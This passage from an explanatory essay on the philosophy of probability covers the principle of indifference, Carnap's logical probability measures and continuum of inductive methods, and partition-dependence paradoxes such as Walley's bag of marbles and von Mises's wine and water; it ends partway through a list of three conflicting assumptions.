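# Probability under ignorance: Carnap's logical probability, the principle of indifference and Walley's probability intervals

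## What is the principle of indifference, and why would anyone need it?

The principle of indifference is a rule for assigning probabilities when there is no evidence. If nothing a person knows favours one of several alternatives over the others, each gets the same probability, so two alternatives get one half each and ten get one tenth each. Mathematicians relied on the principle from the early days of probability theory. In the twentieth century the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used a version of it as the basis for a formal logic of induction (reasoning whose premises do not guarantee its conclusion). Critics have found contradictions in the principle since the nineteenth century.

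Peter Walley, a statistician at the University of Western Australia, illustrated the difficulty with a bag of marbles about whose contents we have no information (Walley 1996, *Inferences from Multinomial Data*). Someone holding the closed bag intends to shake it and draw one marble, and asks, "What is the probability that I will draw a red marble?" (quoted in Bernard 2006, *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*). We don't know how many marbles there are, what colours they have, or whether any are red. We may not even be able to list the possible outcomes. Walley also asked what we could conclude about red on a later draw after six draws gave blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, in that order.

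Equal probabilities are easier to justify for a fair die than for the colours in the bag. Someone who has examined the die and found it to be a uniform cube has a physical reason to treat its six faces alike, and can throw it a few thousand times if doubts remain. Assigning one sixth to each face is then a claim about the die, whereas equal probabilities for the colours would not be based on any fact about the bag.

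The French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace saw that this difference matters. Laplace, in *Mémoire sur les probabilités*, a paper of 1781, compared a coin with a game between two players of unknown skill. Heads has probability 1/2 because the metal is homogeneous and the two faces are alike. Player A also has probability 1/2 of winning a game, but only because we have no reason to think A stronger than B. Laplace called the coin's probability absolute and the player's relative to the state of our knowledge, and he warned that calculating with both in the same way leads to errors. The chance of two heads in a row is 1/4. Now suppose that one of the players, we do not know which, wins three games out of four. A's chance of taking the first two games is then either 9/16 or 1/16, and since we have no reason to prefer either figure, Laplace's method is to average them, which gives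 5/16. In general, if the stronger player wins each game with probability (1 + α)/2, A's chance of winning the first n games is

[(1 + α)ⁿ + (1 − α)ⁿ] / 2ⁿ⁺¹,

and for any α above zero this is greater than 1/2ⁿ as soon as n is greater than 1. So a half that comes from symmetry and a half that comes from ignorance lead to the same bet on one game and to different bets on two.

### Some vocabulary

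A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. A *partition* divides the possibilities into alternatives, exactly one of which is true. The six faces of a die form a partition of the possible throws, and so do "even" and "odd". *Additivity* is the requirement that if two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true equals the sum of their probabilities. The probabilities across a partition must therefore add up to 1, so six equally probable faces get 1/6 each, and "even", which covers three of them, gets 1/2.

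The *conditional probability* of A given B is the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of B, provided the latter is not zero:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

For the fair die, the probability of a six given an even throw is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. *Bayes' rule* follows from this definition. It relates the probability of a hypothesis h before some evidence e, its *prior*, to its probability in the light of that evidence, its *posterior*:

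P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* gives an example in which three machines in a factory make 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day, of which 4%, 2% and 4% respectively are faulty. Someone picks an item at random from the day's output, finds a fault, and wants to know how likely each machine is to have made it. The priors, based on the numbers produced, are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Multiplying each by that machine's fault rate gives about 0.0067, 0.0067 and 0.02. These sum to about 0.033, which is P(e), the probability of picking a faulty item. Dividing each product by P(e) gives posteriors of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the second machine is now a less likely source than before and the other two are more likely.

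Every number in that calculation came from the factory's records. We have no records for the bag, but Bayes' rule still requires a prior.

### The rule and its names

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the classic statement of the principle in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). If we have "no known reason" to ascribe to something one of several alternatives rather than another, then each alternative is equally probable relative to what we know. The probabilities depend on that knowledge, so someone who learns more may have to give up the equal probabilities without having been wrong to hold them before.

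The idea is much older than the name. Keynes credited it to the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli, whose *Ars Conjectandi* was published posthumously in 1713. Bernoulli considered an urn holding known numbers of black and white balls, and saw no reason why any one ball should come out more readily than another. His case is easier than Walley's because he knew what was in the urn. Laplace extended the reasoning to ignorance in general. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), written for a popular audience, he defined the probability of an event as the number of cases favourable to it divided by the number of all possible cases, provided the cases are equally possible. He considered cases equally possible when we are "equally undecided" about their existence.

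That condition matters most, and Laplace called the assessment of possibilities one of the most delicate points in the theory. His example was a mistake by his older colleague Jean d'Alembert about the probability of at least one head in two throws of a coin. D'Alembert counted three cases: heads on the first throw, which makes a second unnecessary; tails followed by heads; and tails twice. Two of the three are favourable, so he answered 2/3. Laplace replied that heads on the first throw has probability 1/2 and each of the other cases only 1/4, so the answer is 3/4. He could correct d'Alembert because he knew something about the coin, but we have no such knowledge about the bag.

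Laplace used the principle of indifference without naming it, though many books credit him with its older name, the "principle of insufficient reason". According to the historical note *The Principle of Indifference*, the German physiologist Johannes von Kries first stated it as a principle in its own right and gave it the older name in 1886. Keynes thought that name clumsy and replaced it with "principle of indifference".

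Keynes stated the rule, which he had renamed, in order to criticise it. He warned that as it stands it can produce contradictions, because the same possibilities can be divided into alternatives in more than one way. He also saw that finding "no known reason" to favour one alternative involves judging that the differences between them are irrelevant. We always know of some difference, or we could not tell the alternatives apart. To treat black and white balls in an urn as equally likely, we must first have decided that colour has no bearing on which ball comes out. That is usually safe, but not if the black balls are iron, the white ones are tin, and someone is drawing them out with a magnet. Keynes's more careful version therefore requires that any relevant evidence we have about one alternative be matched by evidence of the same form about the others. No mechanical procedure settles what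 counts as relevant, and Keynes did not claim that one could.

### Two meanings of "probability"

Much of the hostility to the principle came from people who meant something else by "probability". Carnap separated two concepts, probability1 and probability2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes probability1 as epistemic, meaning that it concerns what the evidence supports, and probability2 as the long-run relative frequency of something, such as the rate of lung cancer in a population. Finding a frequency takes observation, but Carnap held that probability1 is a logical relation between two statements, a hypothesis and a body of evidence, and that we can work out its value from them by analysis alone. Probability1 is also called *logical probability*.

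In *Statistical and Inductive Probability*, a short paper for general readers, Carnap (1955) tied evidential probability to betting. If a hypothesis has probability 3/5 on certain evidence, it would be unreasonable for a person with that evidence, and no other relevant knowledge, to bet on the hypothesis at odds higher than 3 to 2. He illustrated the contrast with long-run frequency by describing three people looking at the same die. The first knows only that it is a regular cube. The second also knows that it is heavily loaded, but not which face the load favours. The third knows that the load favours the ace. The evidential probability of an ace is 1/6 for the first two observers and higher for the third. The die has only one long-run frequency of aces, so these differing values cannot be properties of the die.

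The second observer knows that "one sixth each" is false as a forecast of frequencies, since a loaded die does not show its faces equally often. Carnap accepted that the principle of indifference is absurd if it is about frequencies, and he thought this explained why the frequency theorists of the 1920s rejected it. But he argued that Laplace had never meant it that way. If the principle is a claim about evidence, it means only that the second observer would be arbitrary in trusting one face more than another, and should not let such a preference guide a bet. This seems right, but it leaves open whether having no grounds to prefer any face is a good enough ground for assigning each one a probability of 1/6.

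The bag question divides in the same way. If someone repeatedly draws a marble, puts it back and shakes the bag, red will turn up at a definite rate, equal to the proportion of red marbles in the bag. A person who hasn't seen inside doesn't know that rate and can't discover it by reasoning about their ignorance. Before the first draw, they can sensibly ask how much confidence in red is justified when they have almost no evidence.

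### Why the first numbers cannot come from data

Bayes' rule turns one credence into another. Today's posterior can serve as tomorrow's prior, so a working scientist's priors are usually based on data. But the first prior in this chain came before any observation, and Bayes' rule can't determine what it should be.

Laplace's essay gives an example in which the answer depends on the principle of indifference. An urn contains two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. What is the probability that a third draw will be white? The draws have ruled out two black balls, so either the urn is mixed or both balls are white. A mixed urn yields two whites in a row with probability 1/4, and an all-white urn does so with probability 1. Laplace treated the two hypotheses as equally probable before the draws, which gave posterior probabilities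 of 1/5 for the mixed urn and 4/5 for the all-white one. The probability of a third white is then 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1, or 9/10.

Someone who began by thinking a mixed urn four times as probable as an all-white one would, after the same two draws, give the hypotheses even odds and a third white draw a probability of 3/4. Both people have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence. After ten white draws in a row, both would give another white draw a probability above 0.99. After two draws their probabilities still differ widely, and before the first draw their opinions rest only on their starting values.

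Carnap noted that any starting probabilities for the complete descriptions of what might be the case, if they add up to one, fix the probability of every hypothesis on every possible body of evidence. Each choice of starting probabilities is an inductive method, and the laws of probability do not single out any one. He observed that most writers since the classical period had accepted some form of the principle of indifference and had thereby avoided an "otherwise unlimited arbitrariness".

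Subjectivists accept this arbitrariness. They take probabilities to be personal degrees of belief that need only obey the probability axioms, so two people may start from different priors without either being at fault. Keynes and Carnap could not accept it, because they held that probability is a logical relation between evidence and hypothesis, which cannot vary with a person's temperament. They needed a rule to fix the starting values, and the obvious candidate was to treat alternatives equally when the evidence does not distinguish them. Keynes also needed such a rule to have numerical probabilities at all. He believed that many probabilities have no numerical value, and that we can assign numbers only where we can first find a set of equally probable alternatives to count, which requires a rule for recognising them.

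The dates in this story run as follows.

- 1812 and 1814: Laplace publishes his *Théorie analytique des probabilités* and then the popular essay, with probability defined by counting equally possible cases.
- 1921: Keynes revives the evidential conception after decades in which the frequency view had been gaining ground, and gives the principle of indifference its present name.
- 1950 and 1952: Carnap, a German-born philosopher who had belonged to the Vienna Circle of logical empiricists, publishes *Logical Foundations of Probability* and *The Continuum of Inductive Methods*. In the first he applies a restricted form of the principle to complete descriptions of a small, simplified world. The second sets out an infinite family of methods for learning from experience.
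- 1991: Walley publishes *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, a general theory in which a probability need not be a single number.
- 1996: Walley applies that theory to the bag of marbles.

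## How did Carnap turn ignorance into numbers?

Carnap began by listing every way things could be. To keep the list manageable, he described the world in a small artificial language with *names*, one for each thing, and *predicates*, which stand for the properties those things may have. Suppose the bag holds three marbles and each is either red or blue. We can name them a, b and c, in the order we will draw them. We need only one predicate, "is red", because a marble that isn't red must be blue. This assumes that we know which colours are possible, which we don't in Walley's version of the question.

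A *state description* gives the colour of each named marble, such as "a is red, b is red, c is blue", or RRB for short. Each marble has two possible colours, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 state descriptions, and exactly one of them is true. A *structure description* gives only the number of marbles of each colour. For example, "two red, one blue" covers the three state descriptions RRB, RBR and BRR. There are four structure descriptions, since the number of reds can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. A bag of 100 marbles would have 101 structure descriptions and more than 10³⁰ state descriptions.

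Carnap required that different names in the language stand for different things, and that no predicate entail or exclude another. At first he also required the predicates to be complete, meaning that they can express every way the individuals differ. If our marbles also came in two sizes, a language with only a colour predicate would be incomplete, and adding a predicate for size could change the probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Carnap later dropped this condition, which it is hard to imagine any scientific language meeting.

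### From weights to probabilities

Next, we give each state description a weight. The weights must add up to 1, and each must be greater than zero so that we rule out no possibility before seeing any evidence. Carnap called such an assignment a *measure*, written m. The *range* of a sentence is the set of state descriptions in which it is true, and the sentence's initial probability is the total weight of its range. For example, "a and b are both red" is true in RRR and RRB, so its initial probability is the sum of those two weights.

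The degree to which evidence e supports a hypothesis h, written c(h, e), is then the conditional probability of h given e, calculated from these weights. Carnap's 1945 paper *On Inductive Logic* presents this as an extension of deductive logic. If e entails h, the whole range of e lies inside the range of h. If c(h, e) = 3/4, three quarters of the range of e lies inside the range of h, so e "partially" entails h. But this fraction is defined only after someone has chosen the weights, which deductive logic does not supply.

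### Equal weights on state descriptions

Before we observe any of the marbles, we seem to have no reason to think RRB less probable than RRR or BRB. The principle of indifference would then give each of the eight states a weight of 1/8. This measure is called *m-dagger*, after the symbol Carnap used for it in 1950.

Under m-dagger, the first marble has probability 1/2 of being red because it is red in four of the eight states. The first two are both red in RRR and RRB, which together have weight 1/4. All three are red only in RRR, with weight 1/8. So after two reds, the probability that the third marble is red is 1/8 divided by 1/4, or 1/2.

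It was also 1/2 before we drew anything, and it would still be 1/2 if the first two marbles had been blue, or one of each colour. Carnap showed that the same holds for longer runs. With 101 individuals and a single property, the last individual has probability 1/2 of having the property whether 100, 50 or none of the others had it. He concluded that adopting this measure would amount to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

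Suppose instead we knew that someone had tossed a fair coin for each marble and painted it red for heads and blue for tails. Each of the eight states would then have probability 1/8, and seeing two of the marbles would not help us guess the colour of the third. So m-dagger gives a person who knows nothing about the marbles the same credences as a person who knows that a fair coin decided each colour separately. Only the second person has a good reason not to learn from the draws.

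Carnap rejected m-dagger, but his 1955 paper lists Charles Sanders Peirce (in 1883) and Ludwig Wittgenstein (in 1921) among its advocates, along with Keynes, who used it in one chapter of his *Treatise* while arguing elsewhere that we must learn from experience. Carnap thought they had gone wrong by never stating what a reasonable inductive method has to do. His own statement, which he called the principle of learning from experience, was that, other things being equal, a future event is more probable the more frequently similar events have occurred in similar circumstances.

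### Equal weights on structure descriptions

Carnap's preferred measure, *m-star*, gives each of the four structure descriptions a weight of 1/4, then divides that weight equally among the states it covers. "Three red" covers only RRR, which gets the whole 1/4. "Two red, one blue" covers three states, which get 1/12 each.

| Structure description | State descriptions | Weight of each state, m-dagger | Weight of each state, m-star |
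|---|---|---|---|
| Three red | RRR | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Two red, one blue | RRB, RBR, BRR | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| One red, two blue | RBB, BRB, BBR | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Three blue | BBB | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The first marble still has probability 1/2 of being red, since 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/2. The first two are red with probability 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, and all three are red with probability 1/4. So after two reds, the probability of a third is 1/4 divided by 1/3, or 3/4. After two blues, the probability of red falls to 1/4, and after one of each it is 1/2.

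The two measures agree about any single marble before the first draw, but disagree about how likely the marbles are to match. Under m-dagger the probability that all three have the same colour is 1/4, and under m-star it is 1/2. Someone who uses m-star considers a uniform bag more likely from the start, which is why drawing a red marble raises their expectation of further reds. Their probabilities are the same as if someone had picked the number of red marbles at random from 0, 1, 2 and 3, and then put the marbles in random order. Carnap saw this tilt towards uniformity as an advantage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he offered it as a substitute for the old metaphysical principle that nature is uniform. The substitute makes no explicit assumption about nature, but it affects what a person expects to find in the bag.

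If the first n marbles are all red, m-star gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one is red, which is 11/12 after ten reds. This is Laplace's *rule of succession*. Carnap derived it as a theorem for a language with one predicate. Laplace had applied it to any property, and Carnap pointed out that this unrestricted rule is inconsistent. He avoided the inconsistency by applying m-star to only one way of dividing up the properties.

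The probability for the next draw does not depend on how many marbles there are. M-star gives a probability of 1/3 that the first two marbles are red, whether the bag holds two, four or four thousand. But the number greatly affects the probability of general statements. If a bag holds N marbles and the first s are all red, the probability that every marble in it is red is (s + 1)/(N + 1). After 100 reds from a bag of a million, the probability that the next marble is red is about 0.99, but the probability that they are all red is only about 1 in 10,000. For an infinite collection, the probability that all are red is zero, however many reds we have seen.

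On this account, no law of nature with infinitely many instances could become probable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the better-known problems with Carnap's system. Carnap replied that we rarely need the probability of the law itself. He thought an engineer who calls a law of mechanics reliable would bet only that it will hold for this bridge, and perhaps for any bridge built in the next thousand years, not that it has no exception anywhere in space and time. The engineer needs the probability that the next case will conform, which under m-star approaches 1 as favourable cases accumulate. This is a fair description of engineering, but it does not help a physicist who wants to know how likely a law is to be true. Later logicians, including Jaakko Hintikka, looked for systems that don't give such laws zero probability.

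### What Carnap thought of the principle of indifference

Both measures apply the principle of indifference: m-dagger applies it to state descriptions, while m-star applies it first to structure descriptions and then to the state descriptions within each. Carnap's remarks on the principle seem at first to contradict one another. In 1945 he wrote that it "must be abandoned" because it is far too general and leads to contradictions, and he repeated this in *Logical Foundations of Probability* in 1950. But in 1955 he called it one of the basic principles of the theory of inductive probability and defended it against the frequency theorists.

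The conflict is mostly about scope. Carnap gave up the rule in its classical form, which applies to any hypotheses, but kept a narrower requirement called *symmetry*. Under symmetry, two state descriptions get the same weight if they differ only in which individual is which, so RRB, RBR and BRR must have equal weights. In a passage of his 1950 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes at length, Carnap argues that if a and b are red and we know nothing about c or d, we have no rational ground to expect red of c more than of d, because the evidence has the same logical relation to both. Deductive logic already treats individuals this way, since a valid argument stays valid when one name is swapped for another throughout. The British philosopher W. E. Johnson had introduced the same requirement in a 1924 book. Carnap had read that book and taken notes on it, but had evidently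 forgotten it.

Symmetry is hard to object to when we know nothing that distinguishes the individuals. But Sznajder (2021), in *Probability and confirmation in logical empiricism*, describes it as a version of the principle of indifference, and reports that critics of Carnap's inductive logic objected mostly to his insistence that rationality requires such versions of the principle.

But symmetry is no reason to prefer m-star to m-dagger, because both satisfy it. They differ in the weights they give to whole structures, and Carnap did not use the principle of indifference to choose those weights. He said that classical writers would have used the principle to justify giving structure descriptions equal weights. He thought that reasoning was invalid, because structure descriptions differ in their logical features. In our example, "three red" covers one state and "two red, one blue" covers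 three. He also did not think m-star's simplicity was a sufficient reason to choose it. He held that the choice could be justified "only by the consequences to which the definition leads".

Carnap judged those consequences by comparing them with how scientists and ordinary people already reason. The main consequence was learning from experience, and another was caution after a short run of observations. Some authors had used the *straight rule*, which takes the observed frequency as the probability for the next case. After three reds in three draws, the straight rule makes a fourth red certain, which Carnap found hardly acceptable, whereas m-star gives it a probability of 4/5. He also found that m-star gives more weight to varied evidence. In an example with two kinds of specimen, 100 successful tests of a law, 50 on each kind, supported the law more than four times as strongly as 200 tests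 of which 198 were on one kind.

These are good reasons to prefer m-star to m-dagger. But a person could not find them by examining their own ignorance about the bag, and they would support any other measure with similar consequences. Carnap acknowledged this in 1950, writing that he did not claim m-star was perfectly adequate, let alone the only adequate choice, and that it would be enough for the time being if it was better than earlier methods. Sznajder observes that early critics still thought he had endorsed a single rational measure.

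### The continuum of inductive methods

Carnap soon found that infinitely many measures allow learning from experience. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952) he arranged them in a single family, and both m-dagger and m-star belong to it. Suppose there are k kinds of thing, such as colours, and that n observations have turned up n_j things of kind j. The probability that the next thing is of kind j is then

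P(next is of kind j) = (n_j + λ/k) / (n + λ),

where λ (the Greek letter lambda) is a number from zero upwards that the user chooses.

The formula assumes that the probability of kind j depends only on n_j and n, and not on how the remaining observations divide among the other kinds. Terrence Fine traces this assumption to Johnson in the textbook chapter *Logical (Conditional) Probability*. In Walley's example, six draws gave one red marble, three blue and two green. If we knew that these were the only possible colours, and set λ at 3, the probability of red on the next draw would be (1 + 1)/(6 + 3), or 2/9. It would still be 2/9 if the other five marbles had all been blue. The formula also needs a value for k, the number of possible colours, and a different value could give a different answer.

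We can rewrite the right-hand side as a weighted average:

[n/(n + λ)] × (n_j/n) + [λ/(n + λ)] × (1/k).

Carnap called the observed frequency, n_j/n, the empirical factor. He called the probability before any observation, 1/k, the logical factor because it depends only on the language. Choosing λ has the same effect as adding λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the kinds, to the real ones. The two factors have equal weight when the number of real observations equals λ.

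If λ is 0, the logical factor drops out and the formula becomes the straight rule. If λ equals k, each kind starts with one imaginary observation, which gives m-star. With two colours, after two reds in two draws, the probability that the next marble is red is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4, as before. As λ grows, the observations count for less, and in the limit the probability stays at 1/k whatever is observed, which is m-dagger. The table gives values for red and blue marbles.

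| λ | All three marbles the same colour, before any draw | Next marble red, after 2 reds in 2 draws | Next marble red, after 80 reds in 100 draws from a larger bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight rule, as a limit) | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 2 (m-star) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Infinite (m-dagger) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For any finite λ, the probability approaches the observed frequency as the draws go on, so people who choose different values of λ will reach similar probabilities if they see enough marbles. For values of λ from 0 to 10, the probabilities range from 0.58 to 1 after two draws but differ by no more than 0.03 after 100.

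### What choosing λ involves

λ measures caution, in the sense of how much evidence a person wants before moving away from equal probabilities, but it also reflects an opinion about the bag. Fine explains that a small λ corresponds to expecting some kinds to turn up much more often than others, and a large λ to expecting them to occur about equally often. The second column of the table shows the same thing. As λ approaches zero, the person becomes almost certain, before looking at any marbles, that all three are the same colour. That is why the straight rule makes a second red certain after only one.

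A person with a small λ will predict the marbles better than a person with a large one if they all match, and worse if the colours are evenly mixed. Carnap made the general point in the preface to his 1950 book that, for any two inductive methods, the first does better than the second in a series of bets in some state descriptions, so no method is worse than another in every possible world. We would have to know something about the contents of the bag to know which λ would predict best.

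In 1952 Carnap accepted that the choice of λ is practical. He described an inductive method as an instrument for forming expectations, which a person may replace "just as he changes a saw or an automobile" when it no longer satisfies him. This preserved part of his original claim, because once someone has fixed the language and λ, the probability of a third red after two reds follows by logic and arithmetic. But two people with the same language and the same evidence can choose λ = 2 and λ = 10 and get 3/4 and 7/12 without either making a logical error. Subjectivists had made the same point about prior probabilities in general. Carnap had reduced this freedom to the choice of a single number, but only by accepting symmetry and Johnson's assumption.

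Fine notes that Carnap discussed several arguments for choosing λ and that they do not all lead to the same value. One could choose λ by its record, keeping a value only while it predicts well. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objected that judging inductive methods by their results requires a criterion that itself needs justification. The objection seems right to me as far as the foundations go, since moving from past success to future success is itself an induction, and an inductive logic was meant to explain when such a step is reasonable. Carnap later came to think it better to choose a method on principle than by its record, and he kept looking for further axioms to narrow the range.

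## Why does the probability of red change when the colours are divided differently?

We can't use any of Carnap's methods until we say how many kinds of thing there are, and we have no such number for the bag of marbles. Suppose we apply the principle of indifference anyway. The next marble will be either red or not red, and we have no evidence favouring either, so red gets 1/2. But we could also divide the colours into red, blue and other. We have no evidence favouring any of these three, so red gets 1/3. If we then split blue into light and dark, we have four alternatives, and red gets 1/4.

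The probability of red fell only because we divided the other colours more finely, since nobody has looked in the bag. The same method can also raise the probability. Someone who lists the alternatives as crimson, scarlet, other reds and "not red" will give red 3/4. In general, if J of the K alternatives listed are kinds of red, red gets J/K, which can be any fraction between 0 and 1 depending on the list.

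Someone who knows nothing about the bag has as much reason to use one list as another, but can't consistently accept all of these answers. Let p be the probability of red. On the list "red, blue, other", each alternative has probability p, and exactly one of them must occur, so 3p = 1. On the list "red, not red", not red also has probability p. But a marble that is not red is either blue or some other colour, so by additivity not red has probability p + p. Hence p = 2p, so p = 0, which contradicts 3p = 1.

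In *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), the philosopher of science John Norton finds the same structure in all paradoxes of this kind. Someone assigns equal probabilities to the outcomes, redescribes the outcomes, usually by merging two or splitting one, and then assigns equal probabilities again.

*On the Principle of Indifference* (2012), a defence of Laplace's definition of probability, considers someone who divides a pack of cards into spades and non-spades and assigns a probability of 1/2 to drawing a spade. The same reasoning would give 1/2 to each of the other three suits, for a total of 2. We would spot this mistake at once because we know that 13 of the 52 cards are spades. We know nothing comparable about the bag, so we can't correct ourselves in the same way.

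### Keynes and the unseen book

Keynes made the point in *A Treatise on Probability* with the example of a book whose colour we have no evidence about. If "this book is red" has probability 1/2, so do "this book is black" and "this book is blue". These three alternatives exclude one another, yet their probabilities add up to 3/2.

A defender of the principle might reply that we have relevant evidence, since we know that a book can't be two colours at once. Keynes answered that this is knowledge about colours, not about the book. If the principle applied only where we lacked that sort of knowledge, it would have almost no use. He also didn't think it would help to count the rival colours first, because any proposition has infinitely many rivals. For example, "this book is red" is incompatible with "this book is not red and was printed in London" and with "this book is not red and has 300 pages".

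He also derived an absurdity without using rival colours. If we have no evidence about some object, the crude principle gives 1/2 to "it is red" and 1/2 to "it is a red book". The conditional probability that it is a book, given that it is red, is then 1/2 divided by 1/2, which is 1, so if the object is red, it is certain to be a book.

The economist and logician William Stanley Jevons gave probability 1/2 to the statement "A Platythliptic Coefficient is positive", although his readers could not know what such a coefficient was. Keynes asked whether Jevons would give the same probability to "A Platythliptic Coefficient is a perfect cube". A probability of 1/2 looks reasonable for the first statement only because we already know that "positive" divides numbers into two similar classes.

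An example from Keynes counts against preferring the longer list because it draws more distinctions. If we know nothing about the areas or populations of countries, a man is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France, so he is twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But if we had started with "the British Isles" as a single name, we would have called the two equally likely. Keynes did not find it plausible that the number of names we know for the parts of a territory is evidence about where people live. Likewise, the number of words we have for blue is no evidence about how many blue marbles are in a bag.

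### One probability for each vocabulary

Carnap avoided the contradiction by using only one list of colours at a time, but his probabilities depend on the list. In a language that sorts marbles into k basic colours, both of his measures give red a probability of 1/k before any draw. Under m-dagger, all state descriptions have equal weight, and the first marble is red in one kth of them. Under m-star, swapping any two colour words, such as "red" and "blue", turns every structure description into one of equal weight, so all k colours must be equally probable.

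Carnap called the number of basic kinds a property covers its *width*, w, and gave the property an initial probability of w/k, where k is the total number of basic kinds. With three basic colours, red has probability 1/3 and not red has 2/3. Carnap thought the neglect of width was one of the decisive defects of the classical theory, because Laplace had given every property an initial probability of 1/2. Suppose a language has three independent predicates, "red", "large" and "glossy", and so eight basic kinds. Being red, large and glossy covers one kind, and being at least one of these covers seven. Carnap's method gives these properties probabilities of 1/8 and 7/8, whereas Laplace's would give both 1/2.

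Carnap held that a degree of confirmation is relative to a language as well as to the evidence, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the standard paradoxes fail as objections to him. This clears him of inconsistency, but two people who know nothing about the bag can still give red different probabilities without misapplying the method. Someone with two colour terms gives it 1/2, and someone with ten gives it 1/10. Carnap regarded the choice of a language as an important problem in its own right. In an established science there may be good reasons to prefer one vocabulary, but it is hard to see what reasons we could have in the case of the bag.

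Even when we agree on the colours, we can list the possibilities for the whole collection in more than one way. Keynes took an example from von Kries in which two cards from different packs lie face down, and someone turns one over and finds it black. The probability that the other card is black is then 1/2 if we weight the possibilities by m-dagger and 2/3 if we weight them by m-star. Keynes remarked that a firm believer in the principle of indifference would doubtless adopt the hypothesis "which enters his mind first".

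### After six draws

The probability of red before any draw depends on how the colours are divided, but this would matter less if a little evidence removed the dependence. In Walley's example, one of the first six marbles drawn is red. Under m-star, the member of Carnap's continuum with λ = k, the probability that the next marble is red is then (1 + 1)/(6 + k). The table compares this with the probability before any draw and the probability after a much longer run with the same proportion of reds.

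| Number of colours, k | Before any draw | After 1 red in 6 draws | After 100 reds in 600 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.168 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.166 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.144 |

After one red in six draws, a person who divides the possibilities into two colours considers red twice as likely as a person who divides them into ten. The first person had expected red half the time, so the draws lower their probability of red. The second had expected it a tenth of the time, so the same draws raise theirs. With six colours, the probability would stay at 1/6.

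Dividing red itself more finely has a larger effect. With nine shades of red and a single category for everything else, the probability that the next marble is some shade of red after the same six draws is (1 + 9)/(6 + 10), or 0.625, even though five of the six marbles were not red. Bernard points out that if we can choose the categories freely, this rule can give any value from 0 to 1, whatever the data.

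A new distinction can also change how much we learn from draws, even if it leaves the starting probability the same. If we distinguish two sizes as well as two colours, there are four kinds of marble, two of them red, so red still starts at 1/2. But after one red in six draws, its probability is (1 + 2)/(6 + 4), or 0.30, compared with 0.25 when we distinguish only colour. This happens even if the marbles' sizes have no connection with their colours.

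The effect of how the colours are divided fades as the draws accumulate, because m-star gives the starting probability a weight of k/(n + k), where k is the number of colours and n is the number of draws. After 50 draws that weight is about 4% with two colours, but still 50% with fifty. The weight therefore depends on the number of draws per category. Six hundred draws are plenty for ten colours, but if one marble in six has been red, they would leave the probability of red at only 0.063 with a thousand shades.

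We could limit the effect by fixing λ, so that it no longer grows with the number of colours. A rule that Perks proposed in 1947, one of those Bernard compares, amounts to setting λ at 1. After one red in six draws it gives a value between 1/7 and 2/7, however we divide the colours. This is an improvement, but before the first draw the rule still gives J/K, which can be any fraction between 0 and 1. The straight rule is the only one on Bernard's list that doesn't depend on the categories, and it gives no value before the first draw.

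Walley turned the complaint into a requirement that inferences from observations should not depend on the *sample space* (the list of possible outcomes) we choose to represent them in. He found that objective Bayesian methods, which take their starting probabilities from a formal rule rather than anyone's opinion, do not meet it. Statisticians still use the requirement as a test, and *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) includes it among the desirable properties of the method it proposes. The requirement seems reasonable for the bag, where we made up the list of colours ourselves. If someone who had seen inside the bag had given us the list, its length might well be evidence that should affect our answer.

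### Wine and water

The same difficulty arises with quantities that vary continuously. Richard von Mises, a mathematician who defended the frequency view of probability, illustrated it with a glass containing wine and water in unknown proportions. In Norton's version, we know only that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2, and we want to find the probability that the glass contains no more water than wine.

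For a continuous quantity, the principle of indifference gives equal probabilities to intervals of equal length. Suppose we know only that the ratio of water to wine in a mixture lies between 1/2 and 2, an interval of length 3/2. There is no more water than wine if the ratio lies between 1/2 and 1, an interval of length 1/2, so the probability of this is 1/3. But the ratio of wine to water also lies between 1/2 and 2, and there is no more water than wine if this second ratio lies between 1 and 2, an interval of length 1. If we apply the principle to the second ratio, the probability is 2/3.

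Taking reciprocals stretches some intervals and shrinks others, so probabilities spread evenly over the ratio of wine to water are spread unevenly over the ratio of water to wine. Norton thinks his example is the strongest form of the paradox because neither ratio can be the more natural description, whereas one list of colours might be more natural than the rest. Exchanging the words "wine" and "water" turns each description into the other, so for any reason to prefer one ratio there is a corresponding reason to prefer the other.

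Many writers respond to such puzzles by saying that the problem is not well posed, and that we must first learn which quantity has evenly spread probabilities. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, replies that this amounts to rejecting the principle altogether, since its whole purpose was to supply probabilities when such information is missing. The same objection applies to the bag. We could reasonably ask the person holding it which colours are possible, but we wanted a rule for when they can't or won't tell us.

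### Three assumptions that conflict

The marble argument relies on three assumptions.

1. *Equal treatment within a partition.* If the evidence favours no member of a partition over any other, all its members get the same probability.
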